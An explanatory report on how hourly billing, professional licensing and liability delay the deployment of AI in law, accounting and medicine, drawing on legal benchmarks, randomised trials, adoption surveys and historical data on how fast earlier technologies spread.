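# How billing models, professional licensing and liability slow the use of capable AI, and how to forecast the delay

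## Capability, use, and the rules of three professions

In tests, artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do a growing share of the work of lawyers, accountants and doctors, but in paid practice people still do most of that work themselves. Payment by the hour or by the service, laws that reserve certain work for licensed people, and liability for errors get much of the blame for the delay. Forecasting when AI will change the price of a will, an audit or a scan requires estimating how long these institutions will slow its use, separately from how good it will become.

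The three professions make up a modest share of the American economy by employment and a larger share by spending. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis publishes Bureau of Labor Statistics job counts, which include the self-employed, in its FRED database. Legal services had 1.35 million jobs in 2024, according to FRED's *Employment for Professional, Scientific, and Technical Services*, and the matching FRED series for accounting, tax preparation, bookkeeping and payroll shows 1.32 million. Physicians' offices had 3.01 million, according to FRED's *Employment for Health Care and Social Assistance*. The total is about 5.7 million jobs, or roughly 3.5% of national employment. These counts include receptionists and nurses as well as lawyers and doctors, but exclude companies' in-house lawyers and doctors employed by hospitals.

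Measures of output are less complete. Legal services added $388 billion to the US economy in 2024, about 1.3% of the total, according to FRED's *Gross Domestic Product*. For medicine, the nearest official figure is spending. The *NHE Fact Sheet* from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main public health insurance programmes, puts spending on physician and clinical services at $1,110 billion in 2024, equal to about 3.8% of GDP. Physicians' services alone accounted for $829 billion of that, according to *More utilization drives U.S. health spending to nearly $5.3 billion*, an article from the American Medical Association (AMA), the doctors' professional body. Spending also covers the supplies, equipment and rent that a practice buys, so it overstates medicine's size relative to law's. The national accounts have no separate line for accounting, so employment is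 the only measure that covers all three professions.

### Capability, adoption and deployment

Suppose a company receives a forty-page supply contract and asks its law firm which clauses depart from the company's usual terms. A junior lawyer reads the contract, marks those clauses and suggests changes, and a partner checks the result.

Capability is what an AI system can do to a professional standard when tested, whether or not anyone uses it. For contract review, a tester might give the system contracts that experienced lawyers have already marked and compare its marks with theirs. If a published test finds that a tool matches or beats ordinary professional work on a defined task, the tool counts as proven automation. The task has to be defined because success on one task often doesn't carry over to others. A tool that reliably finds unusual indemnity clauses (promises to cover the other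 side's losses) may be no good at advising a company whether to sign.

Adoption means that a professional, firm or client has started using an AI tool at all. The law firm might subscribe to the contract tool, and the junior lawyer might run it as a second check after reading the whole contract herself. A survey would count the firm as an AI user, though the client's bill would be no smaller.

Deployment means that AI does the task in real, paid work and changes its cost, price or output. The firm has deployed the tool when the tool does the first reading and the junior lawyer goes straight to the clauses it has flagged. The review then takes fewer hours, costs the client less, or leaves the firm time for more contracts.

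The gap is the difference between the share of a profession's work that AI can do and the share it does in deployment. In an invented example, AI can do 60% of lawyers' work and does 10% of it in paid practice, so the gap is 50 percentage points. If those figures rise to 80% and 20% two years later, deployment has doubled but the gap has widened to 60 points. A growing gap therefore doesn't prove that a profession has stopped adopting AI. The delay is measured for a single task, as the number of years from when a tool counts as proven automation to when it is deployed.

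Part of any gap between what AI can do and how much it is used has nothing to do with fees or law. A tool that does well on clean test contracts may do poorly on a scanned one with handwritten amendments, and a firm needs time to reorganise its work around a new tool even when every incentive favours the change.

### Payment, licences and liability

Who gains from faster work depends on how the work is billed. Many law firms bill by the hour, so a quicker contract review earns the firm less unless it raises its rates or fills the freed time with other paid work. A firm that charges a fixed fee for the job keeps the saving from doing it faster. Accountants work under both arrangements. Much of American medicine is fee-for-service, in which an insurer pays a doctor or hospital a set amount for each examination, reading or procedure. A doctor who reads scans faster can bill for more of them,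 but AI work earns nothing if the insurer has set no payment for it.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certifications and licenses* defines a licence as a credential that a government agency awards and that gives legal authority to practise an occupation, whereas a certification comes from a private body and attests only to knowledge or skill. In the United States, the states do most of the licensing. State boards license doctors and accountants, and the state's highest court usually admits lawyers. Licences matter because of reserved tasks, which only a licensed person may legally do or sign. Someone who does a profession's reserved work without its licence commits unauthorised practice. A review requirement is a milder rule that lets AI or an unlicensed assistant do the work but requires a licensed person to check or approve it.

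Liability law determines who pays when the work is wrong. A client or patient harmed by a professional's mistake can sue for negligence, and the court asks whether the professional met the standard of care, meaning the conduct expected of a competent member of the profession. If the junior lawyer relies on the tool and it misses a ruinous clause, the client will seek compensation from the firm and its insurer. Her firm therefore has a reason to make her reread the contract even if the tool misses less than she does on average.

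### How many workers need a licence

Licensing extends far beyond these professions. In the United States, 21.6% of employed people held a licence in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages*. That average covers eleven months because a government shutdown stopped the October survey. The share was 71.3% among healthcare practitioners and technical staff, 59.8% in legal occupations, which include paralegals, and 17.3% in business and financial occupations, which include accountants and many people who need no licence. Accounting is the least restricted of the three professions because anyone may keep a company's books, and the states mainly reserve signing audit reports for licensed accountants.

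In *Analyzing Occupational Licensing Across Nations*, Hartley and Kleiner (2026) combine existing surveys with new ones of their own to cover 44 countries, the most wide-ranging international count. The typical country licenses about a quarter of its workers. The share is lowest in Denmark, at 14%, and highest in India, at 42.5%, with Germany at almost 33%. For the United States they give 28%, well above the Bureau's 21.6%. The two numbers come from different surveys, so the evidence supports only a range, from a fifth to something over a quarter. The US share has clearly grown since the 1950s, when only about 5% of workers needed a licence.

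The figures for poorer countries deserve more caution because they rely on workers' own reports. *Occupational Licensing Around the World* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objected that Hartley and Kleiner dropped respondents who said that their job required a licence but that they didn't have one. Such respondents are probably confused if they live in a rich country, but many in India, where unlicensed work is common, may be telling the truth.

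### Five ways the law keeps a person in the job

A licence is only one of the legal devices that keep humans involved in work. In *Human-by-Law*, an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, Will Rinehart (2026) sorted these devices into five groups.

- Who may act. The law demands a licence for the activity itself, and a machine cannot obtain one. Rinehart considers this the strongest form of exclusion. His legal example is that even a client with a superintelligent AI lawyer needs a human one to file motions (formal requests to a court). He overstates it a little, since individuals in American courts may represent themselves. He also cites a federal court in North Carolina that upheld the state's restriction on drone operators, whose maps and models amounted to surveying without a licence.
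- Who must be present. American freight trains must carry two crew members, while European railways have gone down to one. In law the nearest equivalent is the court hearing, where a company has to appear through a lawyer.
- Who decides. Software may recommend, but only a person may issue the decision that counts in law. A doctor must make the final diagnosis even if an AI system has summarised all the evidence. In the year before Rinehart wrote, seven states passed laws that require human involvement in decisions about insurance coverage or reimbursement.
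- Who controls the machine. Airliners need a pilot and a copilot, though automated systems do much of the flying. A rule that kept a surgeon at the controls of a robot able to operate alone would be the medical version.
- Who bears responsibility. Company officers have to certify regulatory filings, and a securities broker must supervise its trading algorithms. In accounting, an audit firm puts its name to the opinion on a company's accounts, however much of the checking its software did.

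Rinehart classifies these rules and gives examples, but does not estimate how long a delay any of them causes. The groups affect costs differently, which matters for a forecast. A rule about who may act keeps an AI company from selling the service directly to the public, but does not stop a licensed lawyer from using the same AI in her own office. Rules that fix a headcount, as on trains and in cockpits, eliminate the saving in labour, because the law sets the number of people however good the machine becomes.

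When a rule requires a person to make the decision, the labour AI can save depends on how long that person takes to check its work. If a contract review once took six hours and a lawyer now needs one hour to approve the AI's version, labour can fall by at most five-sixths until checking gets faster. How carefully she checks depends on the consequences she would face for a mistake, so in practice the rules on who decides and who is responsible tend to act as a single constraint.

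### For and against licensing

The usual defence of licensing is that the average client cannot easily judge the quality of professional work, even after buying it. A patient who recovers does not know whether the treatment was the cause, and a client who loses in court cannot tell whether a better lawyer would have won. The OECD secretariat's background note *Competition and Regulation in the Professions and Occupations* (2024) calls such services credence goods and explains that governments regulate entry to them to guarantee a certain quality. Kleiner and Soltas's *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (2019) argues that if workers cannot convince clients that they have trained, clients pay only for the average level of training, so workers train too little. A compulsory licence corrects this. It can also protect people other than the client, such as those whom a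 badly treated patient infects.

However, a licence limits who may compete. Because American states license different occupations, Kleiner and Soltas could compare the same occupation across states. Moving an occupation from wholly unlicensed to wholly licensed raised average wages by 15% and cut employment by 29%. Clients were willing to pay more for the extra training, which offset 80% of the rise in price, but there was still a net loss of about 12% of the total benefit that workers and clients draw from the occupation.

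Critics' best domestic example is the supply of American doctors. The Conversable Economist blog quotes figures from Joshua Gottlieb and Sean Nicholson. First-year places in MD-granting medical schools rose 34% between 1980 and 2025, while the population grew by 50% and the number of people over 64 by 140%. Applicants have outnumbered places by more than two to one every year since 2003. The United States has 2.7 practising physicians per thousand people, against an OECD average of 3.8. The count of places omits osteopathic schools, which also train physicians, but the low number of practising physicians also suggests that supply is limited.

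Cross-country comparisons do not rule out safety and quality as reasons for licensing. Marginal Revolution argued that they do, because Denmark, Sweden and France have capable governments and license fewer workers than the United States. But Germany, Australia and Israel are also rich and well governed, and they license heavily, as Hartley and Kleiner acknowledge. The cross-country pattern is also only a correlation, which might arise because governments in poorer countries license more in the hope of raising quality. Most importantly, Kleiner and Soltas state that their results are uninformative about physicians and lawyers. Every state licenses both, so there is no unlicensed state to compare. The best measurements of the costs of licensing come from occupations such as dental assistants and opticians.

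The two accounts lead to different forecasts of what happens once AI has proved itself on a reserved task. If licensing exists mainly to protect clients who cannot judge quality, good published test results should eventually persuade legislators to loosen the rules. If it exists mainly to protect existing practitioners, the same results may increase resistance, since better AI puts more of their income at risk. Each account is probably partly right in all three professions, and the mix probably differs by task.

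### Later, and less certain

The remaining questions are how much these institutions delay deployment and how much less certain they make its date. A fixed delay shifts the whole forecast range without widening it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that firms would otherwise deploy a proven contract tool between 2029 and 2033. If changing the way they charge takes three more years, the range becomes 2032 to 2036.

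A legal barrier can extend the late end of a forecast without moving the early end. One court ruling or statute could remove the barrier next year, or fifty legislatures could leave it in place for decades, so the range might run from 2029 to 2050. Adding a fixed number of years to every forecast will give dates that are too late for the states that change their rules first and too early, perhaps by many years, for those that never change them.

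## Checking that AI can do the work and how much it is used

The delay starts when a tool counts as proven automation, so a forecaster needs that date before asking about fees or licences. If firms refuse a tool because it makes mistakes an ordinary professional would not make, their refusal is sensible and isn't evidence that the rules cause delay. For example, a forecaster might assume that AI could review supply contracts by 2024, find few firms relying on it in 2026, and blame hourly billing for a two-year delay. If the tools became reliable only in 2026, there has been no delay so far, and adding two years to every later task will make the whole forecast too late.

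American governments pay public defenders to represent people too poor to hire a lawyer. These clients do not pay by the hour, so hourly billing cannot explain much of public defenders' caution about AI. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 17 people who work in public defence and finds that adoption was hindered by cost, restrictive office norms, risks to confidentiality, and tools that were not good enough.

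### A test of whole legal assignments

Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, built its Legal Agent Benchmark to resemble the work that a partner gives a junior lawyer. *Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes 1,250 tasks in 24 areas of law. In each task, an AI agent (a model that can open files and write documents over many steps) receives an instruction of about fifty words and a folder of client papers, some of them irrelevant.

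In one task, a fictional buyer is paying $458 million for a software company. The agent must find the contracts that a change of ownership would affect, judge the risk to the deal and write a memo for the deal team and the board. Harvey grades the memo on 57 yes-or-no criteria, which cover nine issues it planted in the documents. Some criteria are simple, such as noticing that one licence stops being exclusive after the sale, while others require adding up the financial exposure across all the contracts. The agent passes only if the memo meets all 57, because one missed risk could change the price or come to light after the deal has closed.

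The benchmark includes 120 private tasks, which outside testers use to score models. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) reports that the leading model fully passed about a quarter of them in an October 2026 run by the testing company Vals AI. By 19 November, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led with 27.1% (Vals AI, *HLAB-Vals-1.1*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra passed 16.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed 5.0%, behind two other Anthropic models. With only 120 tasks, a score near 27% has a standard error of about four percentage points, so the top five models, which scored between 23% and 27%, are effectively tied.

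The share of individual criteria met is far higher: 96.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 94.6% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

A separate run of the private tasks adds a check for invented facts. In Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, a memo that meets every criterion still fails if it contains a fabrication that would mislead the reader on a point of substance. These are the results for five models, each at its highest effort setting:

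| Model | Tasks fully passed | Criteria met | Serious fabrications per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (OpenAI) | 20.8% | 94.4% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 |
| Muse Wonder Full (Meta) | 13.1% | 95.5% | 0.62 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 8.9% | 96.0% | 1.68 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 |

Muse Spark 1.3 met more criteria than the other four but passed fewer than half as many tasks as Astra for Law, which almost never invented anything.

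Scores from different versions of the test are not directly comparable. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 first with 14.2%, twice what its successor scored in November. Artificial Analysis had changed the judges and added the fabrication check in between, so the lower score does not mean that Anthropic's models got worse at law.

### Why 95% can mean 25%

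Suppose a task has *n* requirements and a system meets each one with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that it meets all of them, the full-pass rate, is *p*ⁿ. With 27 requirements and a 95% chance on each, the full-pass rate is 0.95²⁷, or about 25%. The table gives this rate for two lengths of task.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | 27 requirements | 60 requirements |
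|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6% | 0.2% |
| 95% | 25% | 5% |
| 98% | 58% | 30% |
| 99% | 76% | 55% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 94% |

Harvey's tasks average about 60 criteria. Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of criteria and fully passed 27% of tasks. If its misses were independent, it would fully pass only about 10% of tasks with 60 criteria. Its misses probably cluster, so fewer memos fail than if the misses were random. In the takeover task, each planted issue carries four to nine criteria, so a memo that overlooks one clause misses several criteria at once. Tasks with fewer criteria also raise the full-pass rate.

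The full-pass rate can therefore climb quickly late in a system's development. On a 60-requirement task, raising the pass rate on each requirement from 98% to 99% raises the full-pass rate from 30% to 55%. A forecaster who extends the full-pass rate in a straight line will probably predict that reliable AI will arrive later than it does.

Errors in marking compound in the same way. AI models do the marking in both runs, and if they wrongly failed 1% of criteria, a flawless 60-criterion memo would pass only 55% of the time. They can also pass a criterion that the memo did not meet. Before the November run, Harvey removed 17 criteria that were impossible to meet from the private tasks. Until then, no system could have passed the tasks that contained them.

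### Which score to use

If nobody checks the work, the full-pass rate is the one that matters. At 27%, roughly three in four memos would reach the client with at least one requirement unmet. A company selling legal memos directly to the public, without a lawyer's involvement, would need a full-pass rate close to that of the lawyers it hoped to replace.

If a lawyer checks the work, the share of criteria met is more informative, because she only has to supply what is missing. The time she saves depends on how fast she can find the gaps. In an invented example, a memo takes ten hours to write from scratch, the AI's draft misses two or three of 60 criteria, and each miss takes an hour to repair. If she can check the draft in three hours, the job takes about five and a half hours. If she has to reread most of the contracts to be sure nothing is missing, checking might take six hours, and she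 saves only about an hour and a half.

Forecasters make a mistake if they conclude from the 96% that AI can replace the lawyer, or from the 27% that it cannot help her.

Neither score can prove automation, because Harvey's benchmark has no controlled run by human lawyers, according to *Parthenon Law* (2026), a paper about a legal agent system. Human lawyers would fail many of the tasks too. If a lawyer met each criterion 98% of the time and her misses were independent, she would fully pass the 57-criterion takeover task about a third of the time. The paper compares an estimated 12.6 hours of a lawyer's time per task with about ten minutes for the agent, but neither figure was timed directly.

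Other tests do compare AI with people. In Vals AI's first study of legal tools, lawyers supplied by the outsourcing company Cognia did the same work as the software (Artificial Lawyer, *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study*, 2025). Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI built GDPval from real assignments in 44 occupations, using professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, and found that the best models of the time were approaching the experts' standard. Those results predate the current models, so they are a conservative estimate of what AI can do now.

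### Trials of lawyers working with AI

Benchmarks test AI alone, but for some years most paid work will involve a person using it. Randomised trials measure that combination by assigning some people to work with AI and others to work without it. In trials of legal work, the participants have mostly been students.

In the first such trial, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), law students did realistic tasks with or without GPT-4, and graders did not know who had used it. Students worked much faster with GPT-4, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and unevenly, with the largest gains among the weakest students.

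Newer tools also improved quality. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, and Vincent AI, which bases its answers on a database of legal sources. In the trial, 127 students each did two tasks without AI and two with each tool (Needham, 2025). Quality rose on four of the six tasks. On five of the six, students finished 12% to 28% faster with o1-preview and 14% to 37% faster with Vincent AI (LawNext, 2025). Work done with o1-preview contained 11 invented facts or sources, compared with three for Vincent AI.

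Schwarcz and colleagues also report productivity gains of 50% to 130%, which look inconsistent with those time savings. Someone who finishes in 37% less time produces only 59% more per hour, so the larger figures must also include improvements in quality. A forecaster estimating how many hours AI will save should use the time savings.

The most useful trial for forecasting has a defined task and a known right answer. When a defendant does not respond to a debt claim, an American court can check the paperwork and issue a default judgment for the creditor. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, trained 66 law students to check such cases from Los Angeles. Each case ran to about 55 pages and had to meet seven legal requirements. Half the students saw an AI system's recommendation on each requirement, with supporting quotations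 from the documents.

Students using AI were 25.9% faster per requirement and 5.3 percentage points more accurate. The gains were largest where a reviewer had to search many pages for one fact. Errors fell by 62% on one such requirement, the balance of the debt when the original lender wrote it off. Students caught most of the AI's mistakes but accepted some on requirements that unaided students got right.

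The full-pass arithmetic also applies to people. Unaided students were between 78% and 97% accurate on each of the seven requirements. If their errors were independent, they would have judged all seven correctly in about 42% of cases. The same calculation gives 59% for the AI alone and 63% for students with AI. Existing court practice was weaker. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented it entirely. Court staff spend about four minutes on a case, while the students had up to ten. An AI system can therefore make errors on a task like this and still meet the ordinary professional standard.

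The AI in that trial had already proposed an answer to every question, yet the students' time fell by only a quarter. Checking answers takes time, and more capable models will reduce that time only if their answers are also easier to verify. Experienced lawyers might check faster than students, or they might gain less because they need less help. Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* describes a trial with about 100 students that provides some evidence for the second possibility. AI raised the quality of their summaries of legal sources by 50% to 70%, but when they used it to revise their own memos, some of the stronger drafts got worse.

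### Trials of doctors working with AI

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 practising American doctors written cases to diagnose. All could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The doctors with GPT-4 were also slightly faster, but both differences were small enough to be chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 92%.

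GPT-4 alone diagnosed better than the doctors, but doctors who could use it gained almost nothing, probably because they often kept to their own view when it disagreed. In the debt trial, by contrast, students with AI did at least as well as the AI alone on most requirements, and they could check each recommendation against a quotation. Requiring a doctor to make the final diagnosis could therefore lose much of an AI system's accuracy, depending on how the doctor uses it. The diagnostic cases were written summaries, though, and doctors have to question and examine real patients. GPT-4 is also several generations old.

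Kristina Lång and colleagues tested AI software on real patients in the MASAI trial of breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. They randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to that procedure or to one in which the software first rated the risk of cancer, then one radiologist read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones. In the AI group, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 6.4 cancers per thousand women instead of 5.0, with no significant rise in false alarms.

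This is the clearest case of proven automation in the two professions, because the trial defined the task, compared using the software with ordinary practice and measured the result in patients. But the software replaced only the second reader, and a person still read every scan. American clinics usually have one radiologist read each mammogram, so the same software would not save 44% of the readings there.

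General tests of medical AI do not establish that a system can run a clinic appointment. OpenAI's HealthBench, for instance, marks answers in 5,000 health conversations against criteria that physicians wrote, so a high score suggests that a system gives good written advice.

### Measuring use

Worker surveys measure self-reported use of AI. In *From Exposure to Adoption*, Henseke (2026) analysed interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries in 2024 and found that 12% used generative AI in their jobs, with national figures from under 3% to about 25%. American surveys cited in the paper show a rise from 26% of workers in late 2024 to 43% in early 2026.

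Lawyers report far more use of AI. In mid-2026, 94% of 543 British legal professionals were using it, according to LexisNexis' *Scaling up*. LexisNexis sells AI research tools to lawyers, so it benefits from a high number, and its respondents may be keener on technology than lawyers in general. Even if the figure is right, it measures only adoption.

Larger surveys and experiments show that adopting AI can change little. Deloitte surveyed 25,000 British employees and found that most use AI at work but most see very small gains, according to Artificial Lawyer's *AI Gains Slim for Most Staff, Is Legal Different?* (2026). Henseke could not detect any effect of adoption on the tasks that workers do. Jaffe, Immorlica and Stanton (2025) ran a six-month experiment with 7,137 office workers, half of whom received an AI tool built into their email and document software. Those who used it in more than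 half of the weeks spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, a fall of 31%. The average saving among everyone who received the tool, including those who ignored it, was 1.3 hours. The changes came mainly in work that people could reorganise by themselves, but much professional work, such as a contract review that passes from junior lawyer to partner to client, needs several people to change at once.

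Usage logs record what people typed into an AI product, so they don't rely on people's memory. Anthropic publishes usage data sorted by occupation and task. Jadhav and Danve (2026) compared Anthropic's figures for 756 occupations with the results of testing four models on 263 text tasks, and The Dais' *Banking on AI* used data from Anthropic and Microsoft to study Canadian finance. Logs can show which tasks people use AI for, but one company's logs leave out the use of its competitors' products. They also can't show whether a will was drafted by a lawyer for a client or by a law student for practice, or whether anyone used the answer.

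Billing records are the evidence closest to deployment because they count paid hours, fees or procedures, but they are hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues report that billable hours at the largest American law firms were nearly flat in 2025. That could happen if AI did nothing, or if it saved time that new work then filled. Medical insurers' records list the services they paid for, but a radiologist who reads a scan with AI normally sends the same claim for the reading as one who reads without it, so the records can miss the AI altogether. Hours per contract, or readings per radiologist per day, would be better evidence because they relate labour to the amount of work done.

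Some legal use of AI happens outside paid practice. Zhang and colleagues found that the share of American federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases, in which someone had no lawyer reached 16.8% in fiscal 2025, after staying between 9.5% and 12.1% for nearly two decades. They estimated a rise of 6.6 percentage points relative to prisoners' petitions in the same 89 districts, which is consistent with AI making it easier for people to draft their own court papers. A forecast based only on law firms' bills would miss this work because nobody is paid for it. Zhang and colleagues work for micro1, which makes legal AI tests, but their court figures do not rely on those tests.

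To measure the gap between what AI can do and how much it is used, a forecaster needs the share of tasks AI can do and the share it is used for, both from the same list of tasks. A common error is to subtract percentages of different things. AI meets 96% of the criteria in a legal test and 94% of surveyed British lawyers use it, but the two-point difference doesn't measure the gap, because the first is a percentage of criteria and the second is a percentage of people.

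### Scoring what institutions would allow

Some economists directly estimate how much work AI could do and how much of it institutions would permit. They start from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of the tasks in each occupation, and ask AI models to score how well AI could do each task. In *Capable but Not Deployable*, Backman and Makridis (2026) had eight models score 2,199 tasks from 99 finance and insurance occupations several times. The first prompt asked only about technical feasibility. Later prompts described a financial firm, where work must be reviewed, documented and signed off by a responsible person, and then named the regulations that apply.

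Adding institutional context lowered the average feasibility score by about one-fifth, so a group of tasks that averaged 0.60 would fall to about 0.48. Scores fell for all eight models. The drop was largest for regulated jobs that deal with clients, such as lending and financial advice, and smallest for marketing, software and support. This makes sense because a bank answers to a regulator much more for the loans it refuses than for the wording of its advertisements.

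AI models produced both sets of scores, which is a weakness. No bank's compliance department said what it would allow, and nobody tested whether the models could do the tasks. A model given a prompt full of regulations may lower its score because the wording suggests it should, and different wording could change the size of the cut. The models also agreed with one another less as Backman and Makridis added context, so the estimate is least certain where it is meant to measure institutions.

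*Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (Gao and Huang, 2026) compared models' ratings of business risk with experts' ratings. Four models rated 2,087 work activities from 1 to 5, and 31 experts rated a sample of 100. On the 34 activities where the models disagreed most, the models' average was 2.51, and the average from experts in law, ethics and management was 2.86. Where the models agreed, the experts' ratings were slightly lower than the models'. If the same holds in finance, the cut of one-fifth is too small for ambiguous tasks. However, Gao and Huang used small models that anyone can download, and the stronger ones that Backman and Makridis used may judge institutions better.

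Share prices provide a check that does not depend only on the models' opinions. Backman and Makridis found that listed firms whose staff did the most heavily marked-down work underperformed the others by about 25 percentage points in the three years after ChatGPT's release. Sorting firms by technical feasibility alone produced no difference. The gap was outside the range the same method produced for earlier three-year periods. But the result covers one period and a few kinds of firm, and Backman and Makridis do not claim that the restrictions caused it. Anything else that hurt regulated lenders in those years could have produced the same gap.

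Even a perfectly accurate markdown would give only a share of work at one moment, not when that share will change. A task that banks will allow next year could get the same low score as one they will never allow. The scores are therefore more useful for ranking tasks by how strongly institutions restrict them than for estimating how long a delay will last. Compliance officers could test the ranking by scoring the same tasks, and researchers could then compare both sets of scores with the tools that banks have put into production.

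## How long earlier technologies took to spread

A forecaster can use earlier technologies to get a first estimate of the delay for a tool that works, before looking at any profession's rules. Economists have measured how long machines from the cotton spindle to the mobile phone took to reach each country, and the averages run to decades. These averages mostly describe when a technology arrived, whereas the delay in law, accounting and medicine concerns how much of the work a technology does after it arrives.

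### Measuring when a technology arrives

An adoption lag is the number of years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found an average of 45 years. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, covered 25 technologies in 139 countries and found an average of 42 years and a median of 37. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) of the World Intellectual Property Organization, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, added mobile networks and green energy and found a lag of 41 years. The three studies share a method and much of their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent.

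Few countries recorded the first use of a spindle or a telephone, so economists infer the date from the shape of the growth that followed. In simplified form, leaving out an adjustment for national income, the curve they fit is

log(use) = *a* + *b·t* + *c*·ln(*t* − *τ* − *D*)

Here *t* is the year, *τ* is the year of invention and *D* is the lag. The last term climbs steeply just after the technology arrives and then flattens, adding *c*/(*t* − *τ* − *D*) to annual growth. In a hypothetical example, a technology invented in 1900 reached one country after 10 years and another after 40. In 1960 the term adds *c*/50 to annual growth in the first country and *c*/20 in the second, so the second country's curve is steeper and is flattening faster. The estimation uses the bend in the curve to infer when the curve began.

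This fails when the data miss the bend. Comin and Mestieri kept only about 65% of their country-technology pairs, and Fink and colleagues 57%, after dropping implausible or imprecise lags. The data also cover major technologies, so they leave out inventions that never caught on. These are some of the averages from Fink and colleagues:

| Technology | Dated from | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
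| Spindles | 1779 | 117 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Kidney transplants | 1954 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

The lag depends heavily on the starting date. For electric cars it is measured from a General Motors prototype, but for 4G it is measured from the commercial launch in Norway, after most of the development was over. AI has many possible starting dates, so a forecaster could get almost any lag by choosing among them. Starting from a published test of one defined task avoids this problem.

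Adoption lags have shortened steadily. Comin and Mestieri found that in Western countries the lag falls by about 0.8% for each year later a technology appears, which cuts it by a little over half in a century. Extending their trend to a technology from 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, gives a lag of about 8 years. The equivalent trend from Fink and colleagues gives 10 years, but their separate trend for technologies invented after 1990 gives about one year, based on only 12 observations in rich countries. Their abstract reports an average lag of 15 years for technologies since 2000, but the only two in their table, 3G and 4G, average 7 and 2 years.

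Generative AI tools have already spread across countries. According to Fink and colleagues, the United States produced more than 70% of worldwide traffic to these tools at launch and about 25% a month later, because people in other countries had started using them. This rapid spread is weak evidence of how much of an accountant's work the tools do.

### First use and depth of use

The term *a* in the equation raises or lowers the whole curve, and Comin and Mestieri use it to calculate how intensively a country uses a technology after adopting it. The average country in their data used technologies about 47% as intensively as Western countries did. Over two centuries, arrival dates in rich and poor countries drew closer together while the difference in intensity widened, so early arrival has been a poor guide to heavy use.

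Fink and colleagues report that digital technology has begun to reverse this, with developing countries ahead of rich ones on 4G. However, their measure for mobile networks includes everyone a signal reaches, whether or not they own a phone, so it is closer to access than to depth of use.

Both studies measure how intensively countries use a technology by comparing them with rich countries, so neither can show how long rich countries took to use it fully. Historians have studied this most closely for electricity in American factories.

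### Why factories waited for electricity

The economic historian Paul David argued that factories gained little from electric motors until they reorganised around them. Motors supplied about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and 11% in 1904. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that the share had passed half by 1919 and reached nearly 80% in 1929. Manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year for some three decades before 1919, and by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929.

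Steam-powered factories drove their machines with belts from long rotating shafts. *Historical perspective on the value of electricity in American manufacturing* describes three stages in the change to electricity. Owners first used one large motor to turn the old shafts. They then gave each group of machines its own shorter shaft and smaller motor. Finally, they removed the shafts and put a motor on each machine.

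The largest gains came at the last stage. Without overhead shafts, owners could put up lighter, single-storey buildings and arrange machines in the order materials moved through the factory. They could also alter one department without stopping the others. But replacing a factory built for steam while it still worked did not pay, so many owners added motors to their existing equipment and waited until the investment boom of the 1920s to build new plants.

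David and Wright attribute only part of the delay to factory layout. Electricity became much cheaper after about 1914, partly because regional utilities escaped regulation by individual towns and could raise money for large power stations. Saving labour also became worth more. After mass immigration from Europe ended, real hourly industrial wages rose, and after 1920 they were 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier. The surge came when several developments coincided, and the evidence does not show how long each would have taken alone.

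A law firm that has AI read a contract and then has a junior lawyer reread every page is like a factory that used one big electric motor to turn its old shafts. The savings come when the firm changes who reads what and how it charges for the reading.

### Where the 17 years come from

People often say that medical research takes 17 years to reach practice. The usual source is *Managing Clinical Knowledge for Health Care Improvement*, a short review article by Balas and Boren from 2000. They took nine procedures, including flu vaccination, mammography and eye examinations for diabetics, and divided each one's rate of use at the time by the number of years since its landmark trial. Use rose by an average of 3.2 percentage points a year. At that rate, a procedure starting from zero would take 15.6 years to reach half of the patients who should get it.

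They then split the 15.6 years in two. Evidence took at least 6.3 years to reach reviews and textbooks, which left 9.3 years for doctors to act on it. The total of 17 years also includes earlier steps, such as submitting and publishing the research, so 15.6 years is the better match for a forecaster who starts counting when a test is published.

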